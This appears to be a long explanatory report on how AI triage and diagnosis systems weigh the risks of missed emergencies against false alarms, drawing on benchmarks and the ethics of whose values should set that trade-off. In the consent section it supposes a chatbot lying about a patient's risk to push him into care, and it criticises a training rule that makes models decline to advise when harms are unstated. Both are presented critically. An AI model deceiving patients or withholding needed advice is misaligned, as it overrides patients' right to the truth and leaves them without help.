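The probabilities would be doubtful in a clinic. Suppose the conversion table ran from 1 for "very unlikely" to 6 for "very likely". With three possible causes of a tight chest, the lowest possible probability of a heart attack would be 1/13, or about 8%, so the system couldn't distinguish a patient with an 8% chance from one with a 1% chance. Assuming that the factors are independent is also unrealistic, because one medical problem often causes another.

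The utilities are a more serious problem, because the model gets them by guessing what the user wants. Rankings also show little about how much worse one outcome is than another. If the model always ranks a missed heart attack as worse than a wasted night in hospital, the fitted gap between them depends on the other comparisons and on the statistical settings. But the threshold for sending someone to hospital depends on that gap.

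In later work on triage, Yamin and colleagues propose a simpler division of labour in which clinicians supply the cost ratio, the model supplies one probability, and a program compares that probability with a fixed threshold. The program applies the threshold exactly, whereas a model given the ratio in its prompt may follow it only partly.

### Fitting the threshold to local cases

The threshold formula assumes calibrated probabilities, which most of the models in the triage study did not produce. Yamin and colleagues therefore choose the threshold using cases that clinicians have reviewed. The program tries each possible threshold on these cases, weights the errors by the ratio the clinicians want, adds them up, and keeps the threshold with the lowest total.

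Suppose a hospital has 200 reviewed cases, 20 of them emergencies, and a model that greatly overstates risk. The figures below are invented.

| Send in above | Missed emergencies | False alarms | Total cost at 10:1 | Total cost at 2:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 40% | 1 | 60 | 70 | 62 |
| 60% | 3 | 25 | **55** | 31 |
| 80% | 8 | 8 | 88 | **24** |

At 10:1, the formula gives a threshold of 9%, but the best threshold for this model is 60%. The method compensates for the model's exaggerated probabilities without correcting them, because it only has to find the point in the model's ranking where sending patients in stops being worthwhile.

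The fitted threshold can mislead someone who reads it as a statement of values. If the model's probabilities were calibrated, a threshold of 60% would mean that a missed emergency was only two-thirds as bad as a false alarm, but the clinicians asked for missed emergencies to count more than false alarms. A hospital should therefore record the relative weight it wants to give these two errors, along with the threshold that implements it for a particular model.

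The method depends on the model ranking patients well and on each score continuing to correspond to the same true risk. Suppose that patients scored at 60% really have a 9% risk of an emergency, and that 60% is the right threshold because a missed emergency is about 10 times as bad as a false alarm. If the odds of an emergency at each score are four times as high in a new group of patients, a score of 60% corresponds to a risk of about 29%. A hospital that kept the old threshold would be acting as if a missed emergency were only 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

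An update that improves the model can still cause a larger error if the hospital keeps the old threshold. If the new version's probabilities were accurate, a patient with a 50% chance of an emergency would stay home under that threshold. Yamin and colleagues note that hospitals may need to re-estimate the threshold periodically. A hospital would also need to re-estimate it whenever the supplier changes the model, so the supplier would have to announce each change.

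Even a sample with many cases can be too small to set a threshold reliably if few of them have the outcome. If 2.6% of patients have it, a sample of 200 includes only about five such patients, and at 10:1 each missed case counts as much as ten false alarms. One unusual patient could then move the threshold a long way. In the triage study, the researchers used the same labelled cases to pick each threshold and to show its performance, so the results are probably better than a hospital would get on new patients.

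The labels can also contain a value judgement. When reviewers mark a patient as "needs emergency care", they are judging what to do, and may already have allowed for the harm of missing a case. If they mark everyone with at least a 10% chance of a heart attack, and the program then weights each missed label ten times as heavily, the hospital has counted that harm twice. Labels based on patients' later outcomes avoid this but are harder to collect.

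Where there are enough outcomes, correcting the probabilities is more flexible than fitting a threshold, because corrected probabilities work with any cost ratio. A fitted threshold works with only one, so a hospital in the table above that changed its cost ratio from 10:1 to 2:1 would have to go back to its reviewed cases to find the new threshold.

### Choosing which tests to order

Deciding coherently from the evidence in a prompt is not enough if the prompt lacks important information. MediQ, a 2024 benchmark, tested whether models could obtain missing information by asking a patient questions. It used short multiple-choice problems like those in US medical licensing exams, and it did not cover diagnostic tests or their costs.

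*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) converted 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that start with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or model can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model has the full case and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If the published case does not include a requested test, the second model makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would reveal that the test did not lead toward the diagnosis. Each visit costs $300, and test prices come from a US health system.

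The Microsoft researchers also built a system called MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses with probabilities, one picks tests that separate the leading diagnoses, one argues against the top-ranked diagnosis, one objects to poor-value tests, and one checks the others' work for consistency. The table shows the system's results with OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, alongside the comparisons.

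| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians worked under conditions that make their score a poor guide to ordinary practice. They were all generalists and could not consult colleagues, search engines or reference works, although in practice they might have referred such cases to a specialist. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the models' figures cover all 304. That difference does not explain the gap in scores, since the models tended to do better on the recent cases. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the benchmark can't measure how often a system would diagnose a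 disease that wasn't there.

In the fairer comparison, between o3 alone and o3 inside the panel, the panel reached similar accuracy at less than a third of the cost. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 pursued a theory about antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser, confirmed the answer with a blood test, and diagnosed the case correctly for $795.

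More elaborate systems do not always help. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenManus, a general-purpose system that lets a model plan several steps and use tools such as a web browser. In simulated consultations, Meta's Llama-4 correctly diagnosed 51.4% of cases on its own and 60.3% inside the best version of OpenManus. The difference was not statistically significant, and OpenManus processed more than ten times as much text and took about twice as long. MAI-DxO did better, perhaps because its roles were designed around diagnosis, though the two studies used different models and cases.

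### Do models stop at the right time?

Another question or test is worthwhile only if the result might change what the doctor does. A rule based on the value of information would therefore stop when no available test had an expected benefit greater than its cost. MAI-DxO instead stops when the panel's certainty passes a threshold. Stopping at 90% certainty makes sense if every remaining possibility has the same treatment, but it could be a serious mistake if the other 10% is the chance of a heart attack.

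The system budgets for the cost of tests but puts no price on a wrong diagnosis. Going from the budgeted panel to the combined panels costs $4,788 more per patient and yields 5.6 more correct diagnoses per 100 patients, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Anyone who chooses between the two configurations implicitly decides whether a correct diagnosis is worth that much.

Meincke and colleagues looked for signs that Gemini 2.5 Pro considers the value of information when handling simulated emergencies. They regularly asked the model, through a separate channel, for its probabilities of four possible diagnoses. In runs long enough to compare, the probability of the true diagnosis moved by an average of 14.9 percentage points per step early on and 6.2 points later. They interpret this to mean that the model did the most informative tests first.

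The pattern is weak evidence for that, because tests in random order would often produce it too. A probability that has already risen to 90% has little room left to rise. The size of a shift also doesn't determine its value. At a threshold of 9%, lowering the man's estimated chance of a heart attack from 90% to 50% doesn't change the decision, but lowering it from 10% to 8% keeps him at home. On the two cases the expert physician completed, the model spent an average of $660 on tests and the expert spent $346, which suggests the model bought information an experienced doctor could do without.

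The same study reports that the model was always right when it gave the true diagnosis a probability above 60%, but this is true by definition, because no other diagnosis can then have a higher probability. Checking calibration would require grouping the predictions by the probability of the diagnosis the model rated most probable, whether or not it is correct.

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, tested more directly when a model stops waiting for evidence. They broke 1,050 published case reports into about 26 findings each and revealed them one at a time. After each finding, the model could wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses. Three other language models had marked the point where the findings first ruled out every diagnosis but the correct one, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed.

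The smallest of the nine models, Qwen3-8B, committed before that point in 99.1% of cases. Larger and newer models committed early less often, but many of them kept waiting after the evidence was sufficient or never answered. Turning on extended reasoning made seven models commit early in 94% to 99.7% of cases. When the researchers blocked early answers and let the model choose freely from the marked point onwards, accuracy on the affected cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points. Changing the order of the findings before the marked point changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases. Some of this effect could come from runs that ended before the model had seen the same findings in both orders. But outcomes still differed substantially when the model reached the marked point in both orders, with the same evidence and similar probabilities.

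Doctors sometimes have to act before they are certain, as when they treat a suspected stroke. In this benchmark, though, the models could see new findings without penalty, so committing early gave up information for no benefit. The early answers are therefore good evidence that the models' stopping did not follow the value of information. Late answers are not good evidence of this, because waiting did no harm unless the findings ran out. The order of the findings was also fixed, so the experiment could not show whether the models would have picked the right test.

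Feng and colleagues then built a system that separates proposing a diagnosis from submitting it. The model proposes a diagnosis using a reference collection on how to tell similar diseases apart. In a separate call, the model reviews whether the evidence rules out the alternatives and must quote the findings that do. A program checks that the quotations appear word for word in the patient's record. The system submits the diagnosis only if they do and the review found no gap.

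Accuracy rose for all five models tested, by between 12 and 51 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, rising from 34.2% to 85.3%, mostly because it answered more often. Without the system, it left 59.8% of the cases unanswered but was right in about 85% of those it answered. With the system, it left 8.4% unanswered and was right in about 93% of the rest. A low score can therefore result from poor decisions about when to stop rather than from poor diagnosis.

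This design lets a doctor see which findings support the diagnosis, but not whether further testing would be worthwhile. To show that, the system would need numerical values for the burden of each test and delay and the harm of each kind of error. *KlinikeBench* (2026) makes a related point about scoring: one agent can reach a correct diagnosis by asking about a crucial symptom and ordering the right test, while another can reach it by guessing early.

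### Matching the design to what is known about the costs

If a hospital has settled on its costs, the easiest design to check is one that calculates the decision outside the model. The model supplies a probability, the hospital corrects it using local outcomes, and a program applies the threshold. An auditor can repeat any decision. Training a model to apply stated costs is more useful when the costs arrive in ordinary language and differ from patient to patient, or when the hospital can run only a small model. The system should also use the same costs when choosing tests, ordering a scan only if the expected improvement in the decision is worth the expense and delay.

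If people disagree about how much worse one error is than the other, the system should keep the probability separate from that judgement and show the ratio at which the advice would change. For the man at 10%, that ratio is 9:1. A doctor who favours 3:1 and a patient who favours 6:1 would both keep him at home, so they don't need to settle their disagreement, but they would if the patient favoured 20:1. A fitted threshold is less suitable here because it builds in a single ratio. Training a model always to use one ratio would be worse, because nobody could see the ratio in its replies or change it without more training.

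Checking for missing information is useful when nobody has said how bad each kind of error would be, but the check in the October 2026 training study is too strict for an emergency. Under its rule, the correct answer is always to decline to decide if the harm of one error is unstated, whatever the probability. Suppose the man has a 60% chance of a heart attack and nobody has said how bad a false alarm would be. He should still go to hospital unless a wasted night there is more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed heart attack, and hardly anyone would think it is. Declining to advise him would also be a decision, and it would probably harm him.

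A better rule would be to ask about priorities only when plausible answers would lead to different advice. Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system without stated priorities either ask for them or use a stated default that favours safety. For the man at 10%, plausible ratios might run from 5:1 to 20:1. The advice changes within that range, so the question is worth asking if it takes only a moment. If he doesn't answer, a default of 10:1 would send him to hospital, and stating that default would let him see the reason for the advice.

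## Whose values should set the trade-off, and is expected utility the right standard?

If the man with the tight chest has a 10% chance of a heart attack, he should go to hospital under a default that treats a missed heart attack as 10 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. But somebody has to choose that default. People may disagree about it because they differ on how bad each error is, or because some of them also count losses to other people.

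Suppose the man thinks a missed heart attack is 20 times as bad as a wasted night in hospital, and his doctor thinks it is 10 times as bad. Their thresholds are about 5% and 9%, so at 10% both want him to go in. The manager of a crowded emergency department accepts the doctor's figures but also counts the other patients, who wait longer whenever he takes a bed. If that delay is as bad as one wasted night, whether or not he is ill, then sending him in loses 2 units instead of 1 when he is healthy and gains 9 instead of 10 when he is ill. The manager's threshold is therefore 2/(2 + 9), or about 18%, which means he should stay at home. An insurer that also counts its bill as 1 unit gets a threshold of 3/(3 + 8), or about 27%. None of the four has made a medical or arithmetical mistake, and more research on heart attacks would not resolve their disagreement.

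### How far patients and clinicians differ

In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked 72 patients and 50 professionals to choose between a standard bowel cancer screening scan and a hypothetical one that would find one more cancer in every 5,000 people but raise more false alarms. The median patient accepted 4,250 extra false alarms for the additional cancer found, and the median professional accepted 1,250. Investigating someone with a 1 in 2,000 chance of cancer would therefore be worthwhile by the median patient's standard but not by the median professional's.

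Every false alarm in the experiment led to a colonoscopy, and participants learned that about 1 in 500 colonoscopies perforates the bowel. The typical patient was therefore accepting eight or nine perforations for each extra cancer found. Patients may have considered this trade-off carefully, or they may have found the numbers hard to grasp. About a third of the participants who at first accepted even the highest number of false alarms changed their minds after another reminder of the harms.

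Studies of anticoagulants, drugs that prevent strokes but cause bleeding, raise the same doubt. *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* reports that 152 patients gave a disabling stroke 2.6 times the weight of a major bleed outside the skull, and that physicians weighed the outcomes differently. But the plan for *Values and preferences in oral anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation* warns that a gap the same research team had earlier found between patients and clinicians might come from different understandings of the options.

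Doctors also disagree among themselves about chest pain. In a survey described in *Anxiety about anxiety*, 52% of emergency clinicians thought it acceptable to miss fewer than 1% of acute coronary cases, and 44% would accept 1% to 2%. A miss rate doesn't account for false alarms, since sending everyone to hospital would bring it to zero. Dutch family doctors gave limits for both errors. According to *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score*, most would accept missing 0.5% to 2.5% of serious cases and making up to 50 unnecessary referrals per coronary case. If the referral limit applied to the lowest-risk patient worth referring, the threshold for referral would be a coronary risk of about 2%. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* concludes that science can't settle the acceptable ratio, and that people outside medicine should join the discussion.

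### One boy, three letters

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) argues that values enter a model at every stage, from the choice of training data to the wording of a prompt. Its main example is a 14-year-old boy who is shorter than about 90% of boys his age. In a test, his growth hormone peaked at 8 nanograms per millilitre, which is low by the United States standard (above 10 is normal) but normal in many other countries (above 7). Two years of daily injections might add little or nothing to his height. The boy may think even 2 centimetres worth the injections, while his doctor worries about rare side effects, and the insurer and the drug company may disagree with both.

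Yu and colleagues gave this case to GPT-4 in three separate sessions. It strongly recommended treatment when writing as a specialist, refused to pay when writing as an insurance representative, and advised the boy against the injections when writing as his parents.

Two of the prompts dictated the conclusion, so this example shows that GPT-4 would argue for whichever side it was assigned, but not that its judgement changed with its role. The specialist's prompt was for a letter seeking approval, and the parents' prompt was for a letter discouraging the boy. Only the insurer's prompt left the answer open. A better test would be to assign GPT-4 the role and then ask it whether to treat.

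The letters also disagree about the medical evidence, which is not a matter of values. As the specialist, GPT-4 wrote that treatment followed current guidelines, and as the insurer it wrote that the guidelines did not support treatment. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) describes a case of changing advice that Isaac Kohane, one of the co-authors, presented at a training event in 2025, in which the facts stayed the same and only the frame of reference changed. In the three letters, GPT-4's account of the evidence changed even though the boy's test results stayed the same. A role should change how much each outcome counts, but a user who assigns one can't assume that the model's account of the medical evidence will stay the same.

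### The patient's own values

If nobody deliberately chooses a trade-off, the developer's training choices determine it. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of only about 40 contractors. Hardly anyone would defend those contractors' preferences as the right standard for decisions about a patient with chest pain.

The patient has a much better claim, since he is the one who will have the heart attack or lose the night's sleep. The ethicist Rosalind McDougall based an influential argument on this claim in *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019). She examined IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that ranked cancer treatments by how long patients survived free of disease. Some patients with a terminal illness would rather have comfort than more chemotherapy, so a ranking by survival doesn't reflect what they want. McDougall also feared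 that doctors and patients would take the ranking for the correct answer and stop noticing that it contained a value judgement. Medicine could then slide back from shared decisions to "doctor knows best", with the program's judgement replacing the doctor's. She called for "value-flexible" systems, which would rank treatments by the patient's own goals. In her view, discussing those goals only after the program has ranked the options makes them secondary.

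Di Nucci (2019), in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replied that machine learning could take account of a patient's values better than an overworked oncologist does. This supports McDougall's proposal, and McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, answered that she had described opportunities as well as risks. Di Nucci's other reply, that Watson gives advice and the doctor and patient still decide, is harder to answer. He argued that patients should take part in the decision, but that mixing their values into the advice could make it opaque and no longer purely medical.

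Di Nucci's distinction works for a probability, which should be the same whatever the patient wants, but not for a ranking, because no treatment is best until somebody has weighed survival against side effects. A program could satisfy both writers by first showing the likely survival, side effects and time in hospital for each treatment, and then ranking the treatments using weights that the patient can see and change.

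The main difficulty with using only the patient's values is that the patient's choices also affect other people. A man who has a scan for a 1 in 10,000 risk uses a machine that someone else may need. His preferences may also be unstable, like those of the participants who changed their minds about bowel scans, and he has little time to work them out when his chest is tight at midnight.

### Guidelines, institutions and public payers

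A professional guideline gives similar patients similar treatment, whoever is on duty. Smulowitz, Burke and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department*, studied 691 clinicians in Massachusetts. Those at the 25th percentile admitted 36.3% of their emergency patients, and those at the 75th percentile admitted 48.0%. Substantial differences remained after adjusting for the patients' conditions. Anyone can also read and criticise a guideline.

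But a single cut-off has to suit patients who want different things, as the statin example showed. Guidelines also differ between countries, so the boy's hormone level is low by the American standard and normal by another. In a Thai study cited in Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela's *Ethics of medical AI*, Watson's suggestions included the local oncologists' choice in 83% of cases. The oncologists disagreed with Watson partly because they preferred non-American guidelines for some cancers, especially stomach cancer. Telling a model used around the world to "follow the guideline" is therefore incomplete without saying which guideline.

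Hospital staff know local conditions that a national guideline can't account for, such as how many beds are free tonight. In a remote clinic, an unnecessary transfer might take the only ambulance. These differences are a good reason to let institutions adjust a threshold, but institutions also have money at stake. A hospital that earns a fee for each visit gains from false alarms, and an insurer gains from refusing treatment. Either could present a financial preference as a medical one. A paper led by Kohane, announced in the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, proposes labels that disclose such priorities. Disclosure helps most when the patient can seek care elsewhere.

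A public payer can consider everyone who depends on the same budget, including people who would benefit if the money went to something else. It also answers, at least indirectly, to the people whose money it spends. It usually relies on average utilities from surveys, however, and an average may fit few individuals. Yu and colleagues point out that voting has its own limits as a way to combine preferences. Suppose three people rank three options for patients like the man:

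| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hospital | Nurse | Home |
| Ben | Nurse | Home | Hospital |
| Cara | Home | Hospital | Nurse |

Two of the three prefer hospital to the nurse, two prefer the nurse to home, and two prefer home to hospital. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so the result depends on the order in which the pairs are put to a vote.

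The most defensible arrangement uses the patient's own weights for decisions whose losses fall on him, and a public rule for decisions whose losses fall on others. A chatbot advising the man would use his ratio to tell him whether to seek care, and the hospital would use its published ratio to decide how quickly he gets a bed. A chatbot that applied an insurer's ratio without telling him would mislead him, because he would assume the advice was based on his own interests.

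### Is it irrational to prefer a safe ten years?

Even when everyone agrees on whose utilities count, expected utility may be the wrong way to combine them. Suppose a patient can choose between 10 good years for certain and a treatment with a 50% chance of 22 good years and a 50% chance of immediate death. If every year is worth the same, the treatment has the higher expected utility (0.5 × 22 = 11, compared with 10), but many people would still choose the certain 10 years.

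A defender of expected utility can explain this by saying that later years are worth less to them. If 22 years are worth only 18 units, the gamble is worth 9. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013), argues that this explanation is sometimes false. A person may value every year equally and still care especially about how badly things could turn out. In her theory, people have a third attitude besides their probabilities and utilities, which governs how much a chance of doing better counts. For a gamble with two outcomes,

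risk-weighted utility = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance counts as only 25%, so the treatment is worth 0 + 0.25 × 22 = 5.5, and the patient should take the 10 years.

Some choices can't be explained by any utilities at all. Take two decisions about the same patient:

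- **First decision:** 10 years for certain, or an 89% chance of 10 years, a 10% chance of 22 years and a 1% chance of death.
- **Second decision:** an 11% chance of 10 years, or a 10% chance of 22 years, with death otherwise in both cases.

Many people would choose the certain 10 years in the first decision and the chance of 22 years in the second. If death has a utility of zero, then under expected utility the first choice implies that 0.11 × u(10) is greater than 0.10 × u(22), and the second implies the opposite. The economist Maurice Allais devised the original version of this puzzle in the 1950s. Buchak's formula allows both choices. With r(p) = p², the risky option in the first decision is worth 0.99² × 10 + 0.10² × 12 = 9.92, slightly less than the certain option's 10. In the second decision, the chance of 10 years is worth 0.12 and the chance of 22 years is worth 0.22.

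Such an attitude would change the advice to the man with the tight chest. With the utilities from the earlier example (50 at home and 70 in hospital for a heart attack, 100 and 98 for a strained muscle), r(p) = p² lowers the threshold for sending him to hospital from about a 9% chance of a heart attack to about 4.7%. An observer who assumed expected utility would conclude that the chooser considered a missed case about 20 times as bad as a false alarm, although the true ratio on this scale is 10:1. The ratios that researchers infer from models' choices may therefore reflect an attitude to risk as well as a view of how bad each error is.

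Defenders of expected utility reply that the pair of choices in Allais's puzzle is a mistake. The two decisions differ only in an 89% chance of 10 years that both options in the first decision share, and a shared chance shouldn't affect which option is better. They also point out that a risk-weighted chooser will sometimes turn down a free test because its result might be misleading, which would be awkward advice in a clinic. Buchak's supporters can answer that a certain 10 years is different from a likely 10 years to the person who has to live with the outcome. Neither side has a decisive argument, so medicine shouldn't treat patients as confused for wanting the safe option.

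### When the probability is itself uncertain

A chatbot that has read three sentences may not be able to justify any single probability. Suppose the man's chance of a heart attack is either 2% or 20%, depending on facts he hasn't mentioned, and 2% is twice as likely as 20%. The average is 8%, and if the ratio is 10:1, maximizing expected utility means advising him to stay at home.

A more cautious rule judges each action by the worst probability in the range. Keeping him at home has an expected loss of up to 2.0 (at 20%), and sending him in has one of up to 0.98 (at 2%), so he should go. This seems sensible when the probability is little better than a guess. But the rule gives no extra weight to 2%, the more likely figure, and it depends heavily on where the range ends. If the range ran from 0% to 100%, the rule would send everybody to hospital. Under expected utility, a better response to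 a wide range is to find out more. One question about his medical history might show which figure applies, and the value of asking it is easy to calculate.

### Values without a common scale

In some choices, there seems to be no precise rate at which a person would trade one good for another. A woman with advanced cancer may be unable to say whether four more months with chemotherapy are better or worse than two months at home without it. If she valued the two exactly equally, adding a week of life to the chemotherapy option should make her prefer it, but often it wouldn't. This suggests that she has no precise ranking of the options, rather than ranking them as equal.

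A choice she makes because time ran out is poor evidence of what she values, so a program shouldn't reuse the exchange rate it implies in her next decision. This weakens the usual reply, which is that she has to choose anyway and her choice will imply some rate. A better reply is that the program can calculate expected utility under every weighting she finds reasonable, instead of just one. It would recommend an option only if that option comes out best under all of them, and otherwise set out the differences and leave the choice to her. Expected utility would still rule out bad options, but it wouldn't always pick a winner.

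### Consent, rights and fair shares

Suppose the man has a 60% chance of a heart attack and refuses to go to hospital. The chatbot could frighten him into going by telling him the chance is 99%. At 10:1, this would lower his expected loss from 6.0 to 0.4, so a system that chose only by these outcomes would lie.

One fix is to subtract a penalty from the expected utility of lying. With a penalty of 1 unit, the system would be honest with him at 10%, where the gain from going to hospital would be only 0.1, but would still lie at 60%, where the gain would be 5.6. A large enough gain would outweigh any finite penalty, so patients with the most at stake would be the first to lose their right to the truth.

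The alternative is to treat rights as limits on which actions are permitted, which the philosopher Robert Nozick called "side constraints" in the 1970s. The system first removes every action that deceives a patient or overrides a competent patient's refusal, then chooses the remaining action with the highest expected utility. This answers the objection while still using expected utility, and it matches how doctors already treat consent.

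Limits also require judgement about uncertainty. A doctor treating an unconscious patient can't be sure the patient would have agreed. A ban on any risk of acting against someone's wishes would leave the patient untreated, so the rule has to state how likely agreement must be. Setting that figure again means weighing the error of treating a patient who would have refused against the error of not treating one who would have agreed.

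Expected utility also adds up gains without regard to who receives them. For example, two versions of a triage chatbot might each be tested on 100 emergencies among fluent English speakers and 100 among people who speak little English. If the first catches 95 and 65, and the second catches 79 in each group, the first catches two more in total, but many people would choose the second as fairer.

Something similar happened with a standard equation for kidney function. Yu and colleagues explain that the equation adjusted for whether a patient was Black, which its designers added to improve accuracy. Hospitals began to challenge the adjustment in 2020, partly because it could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant. A national task force later recommended an equation without race, to balance accuracy with equity.

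Expected utility can accommodate this objection if society gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. The second chatbot catches 16 fewer cases in one group and 14 more in the badly served group, so it is the better choice if each case in the badly served group counts at least 1.15 times as much. This calculation doesn't determine what the weight should be, but it shows that a small concern for fairness would be enough to favor the second chatbot. Someone who thinks both groups have a right to equal service could instead treat equality as a requirement, and would then have to accept however many additional missed cases resulted.

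### Taking risks for someone else

A person may gamble with his own 10 good years, but a doctor or a chatbot needs some justification for doing it on his behalf. If the patient's attitude to risk is known, it should normally decide the matter, for the same reason that his utilities should. The doctor's or chatbot's own attitude to risk should not decide it. In the Massachusetts study, clinicians who were more tolerant of risk admitted slightly fewer patients than expected, while fear of malpractice suits had no detectable effect.

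An institution might argue that it should be neutral about risk because it treats so many people. If 1,000 patients took the 50% chance of 22 years, the total would almost certainly be between 10,300 and 11,700 years, compared with 10,000 if they all took the safe option. Pooling makes the hospital's total predictable, but it doesn't make any patient safer, and about 500 would die immediately. If the patients would each have chosen the 10 years, the hospital would be overriding all of them to increase its total. Neutrality is easier to defend for small, frequent losses, such as waiting times, which tend to even out for each patient.

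Buchak has proposed that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them using the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Patients who would have accepted more risk lose out under this rule, but nobody has to bear a gamble they could reasonably have refused. The rule is an attractive default for a chatbot that knows almost nothing about its user. However, it isn't always clear which option is cautious. Sending a frail 90-year-old home could end very badly, but so could a night in hospital, which exposes them to infections and falls. Being cautious with one patient also makes others wait longer.

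At a probability of 8%, the man with the tight chest should stay at home under ordinary expected utility but go to hospital under the risk-weighted version with r(p) = p², even though both use the same probability and the same four utilities. A designer who has settled those numbers still has to choose between the two standards, or ask the man which to use.

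## What harm can a hidden trade-off do, and what would catch it?

A triage system applies a trade-off to everybody who uses it, even if nobody chose that trade-off. Suppose 100,000 people contact a health service and 5% of them have an emergency. One system catches 48% of the emergencies and sends 10% of the other patients to hospital, as ChatGPT Health did in the January test. A second system catches 94% and sends 28% of the others to hospital, which is the least favourable combination of the figures that Yamin and colleagues report for the better-performing models.

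| Policy | Emergencies missed | Needless referrals | Patients advised correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 2,600 | 9,500 | 87.9% |
| Second system | 300 | 26,600 | 73.1% |
| Send nobody | 5,000 | 0 | 95.0% |

The second system misses 2,300 fewer emergencies and makes 17,100 more needless referrals. It is better only for someone who thinks a missed emergency is more than about 7.4 times as bad as a needless referral (17,100/2,300). The share of patients advised correctly doesn't help in choosing between the systems, because it counts both errors equally and would be highest if nobody were sent to hospital.

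### Net benefit

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a better measure in 2006, called *net benefit*. It gives credit for each true case caught and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × threshold odds) / number of patients.

The threshold odds are the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case, so they are 0.2 when a missed case is five times as harmful (5:1). The first system catches 2,400 emergencies and raises 9,500 false alarms among 100,000 people. At 5:1, its net benefit is (2,400 − 9,500 × 0.2)/100,000 = 0.005 per patient, equivalent to catching 500 emergencies among those people with no false alarms. The table gives the results in that form.

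| Cost ratio | First system | Second system | Send everybody | Send nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:1 | **500** | −620 | −14,000 | 0 |
| 10:1 | 1,450 | **2,040** | −4,500 | 0 |
| 20:1 | 1,925 | **3,370** | 250 | 0 |

The first system is better at 5:1 and the second is better at 10:1. Adding up the expected costs would rank them the same way, but net benefit also shows whether a system is worth having at all. At 5:1, the second system does more harm than good compared with sending nobody. (For a chatbot, that baseline is artificial. Without one, many people with a tight chest would go to hospital anyway, so a fairer baseline is whatever patients do now.)

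A *decision curve*, which plots net benefit against the threshold, is useful when people disagree about the ratio. If one system has a higher net benefit at every ratio that anyone at the hospital finds reasonable, the hospital can choose it without agreeing on a ratio.

### One policy for every patient

Doctors also apply trade-offs that nobody has written down, and in Massachusetts their admission rates varied widely. A patient whom one doctor wrongly reassures may see a more cautious one on the next visit, but a chatbot will probably apply the same threshold when the patient asks it again.

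Uniformity also makes a bad policy harder to notice. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, point out that variation between clinicians helps expose an individual's bias, because colleagues treat similar patients differently. But once somebody has measured a uniform policy, one change can correct it everywhere, which would be very hard with hundreds of doctors.

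The policy can also change without anybody deciding to change it. Yamin and colleagues found that default ratios shifted with the model and its reasoning level, and treatment decisions seem to vary at least as much. Young and Matthews gave the same pain cases to 24 configurations of 17 models. The share of answers that gave the same reference patient the higher of two opioid doses ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. The configurations also differed in provider, software and prompt format, so the models may not account for the whole range. But a hospital that switched supplier would change all of these at once.

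Users may not know that a switch has happened. The ChatGPT website that Ay and colleagues used showed the label "GPT-5.5 Thinking" but no stable version number. A hospital using the same website could not tell whether a rise in missed cases had followed an update.

### Repairing the wrong part

Yamin and colleagues warn that teaching a system more medicine, the natural response when it keeps sending emergencies home, is the wrong remedy if its probabilities are sound but it weighs errors badly.

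More medical training could make such a system more dangerous. Suppose a patient with asthma has a 30% chance of needing emergency care, and the system sends patients in only when it estimates that chance at above 50%. If its estimates are noisy, it will occasionally estimate 55% and send him in. If better training makes its estimates accurate, it will estimate 30% every time and keep him at home, so it will miss every emergency among patients like him.

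Lowering the threshold can be the wrong fix too. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 41-year-old woman who tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds as she lifted a suitcase, a pattern that suggests bleeding around the brain. The tool doesn't ask how the headache began, and assigns her to routine follow-up. A threshold low enough to catch her would also send in many people with ordinary headaches. A single question about how the pain began would distinguish her from most of them.

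Models seem poor at recognising when they have too little information to decide. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test of 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which researchers cut the patient's history to a fifth. The share of cases in which the models recognised that they could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and they did not consider a wider range of diagnoses.

### When income changes the advice

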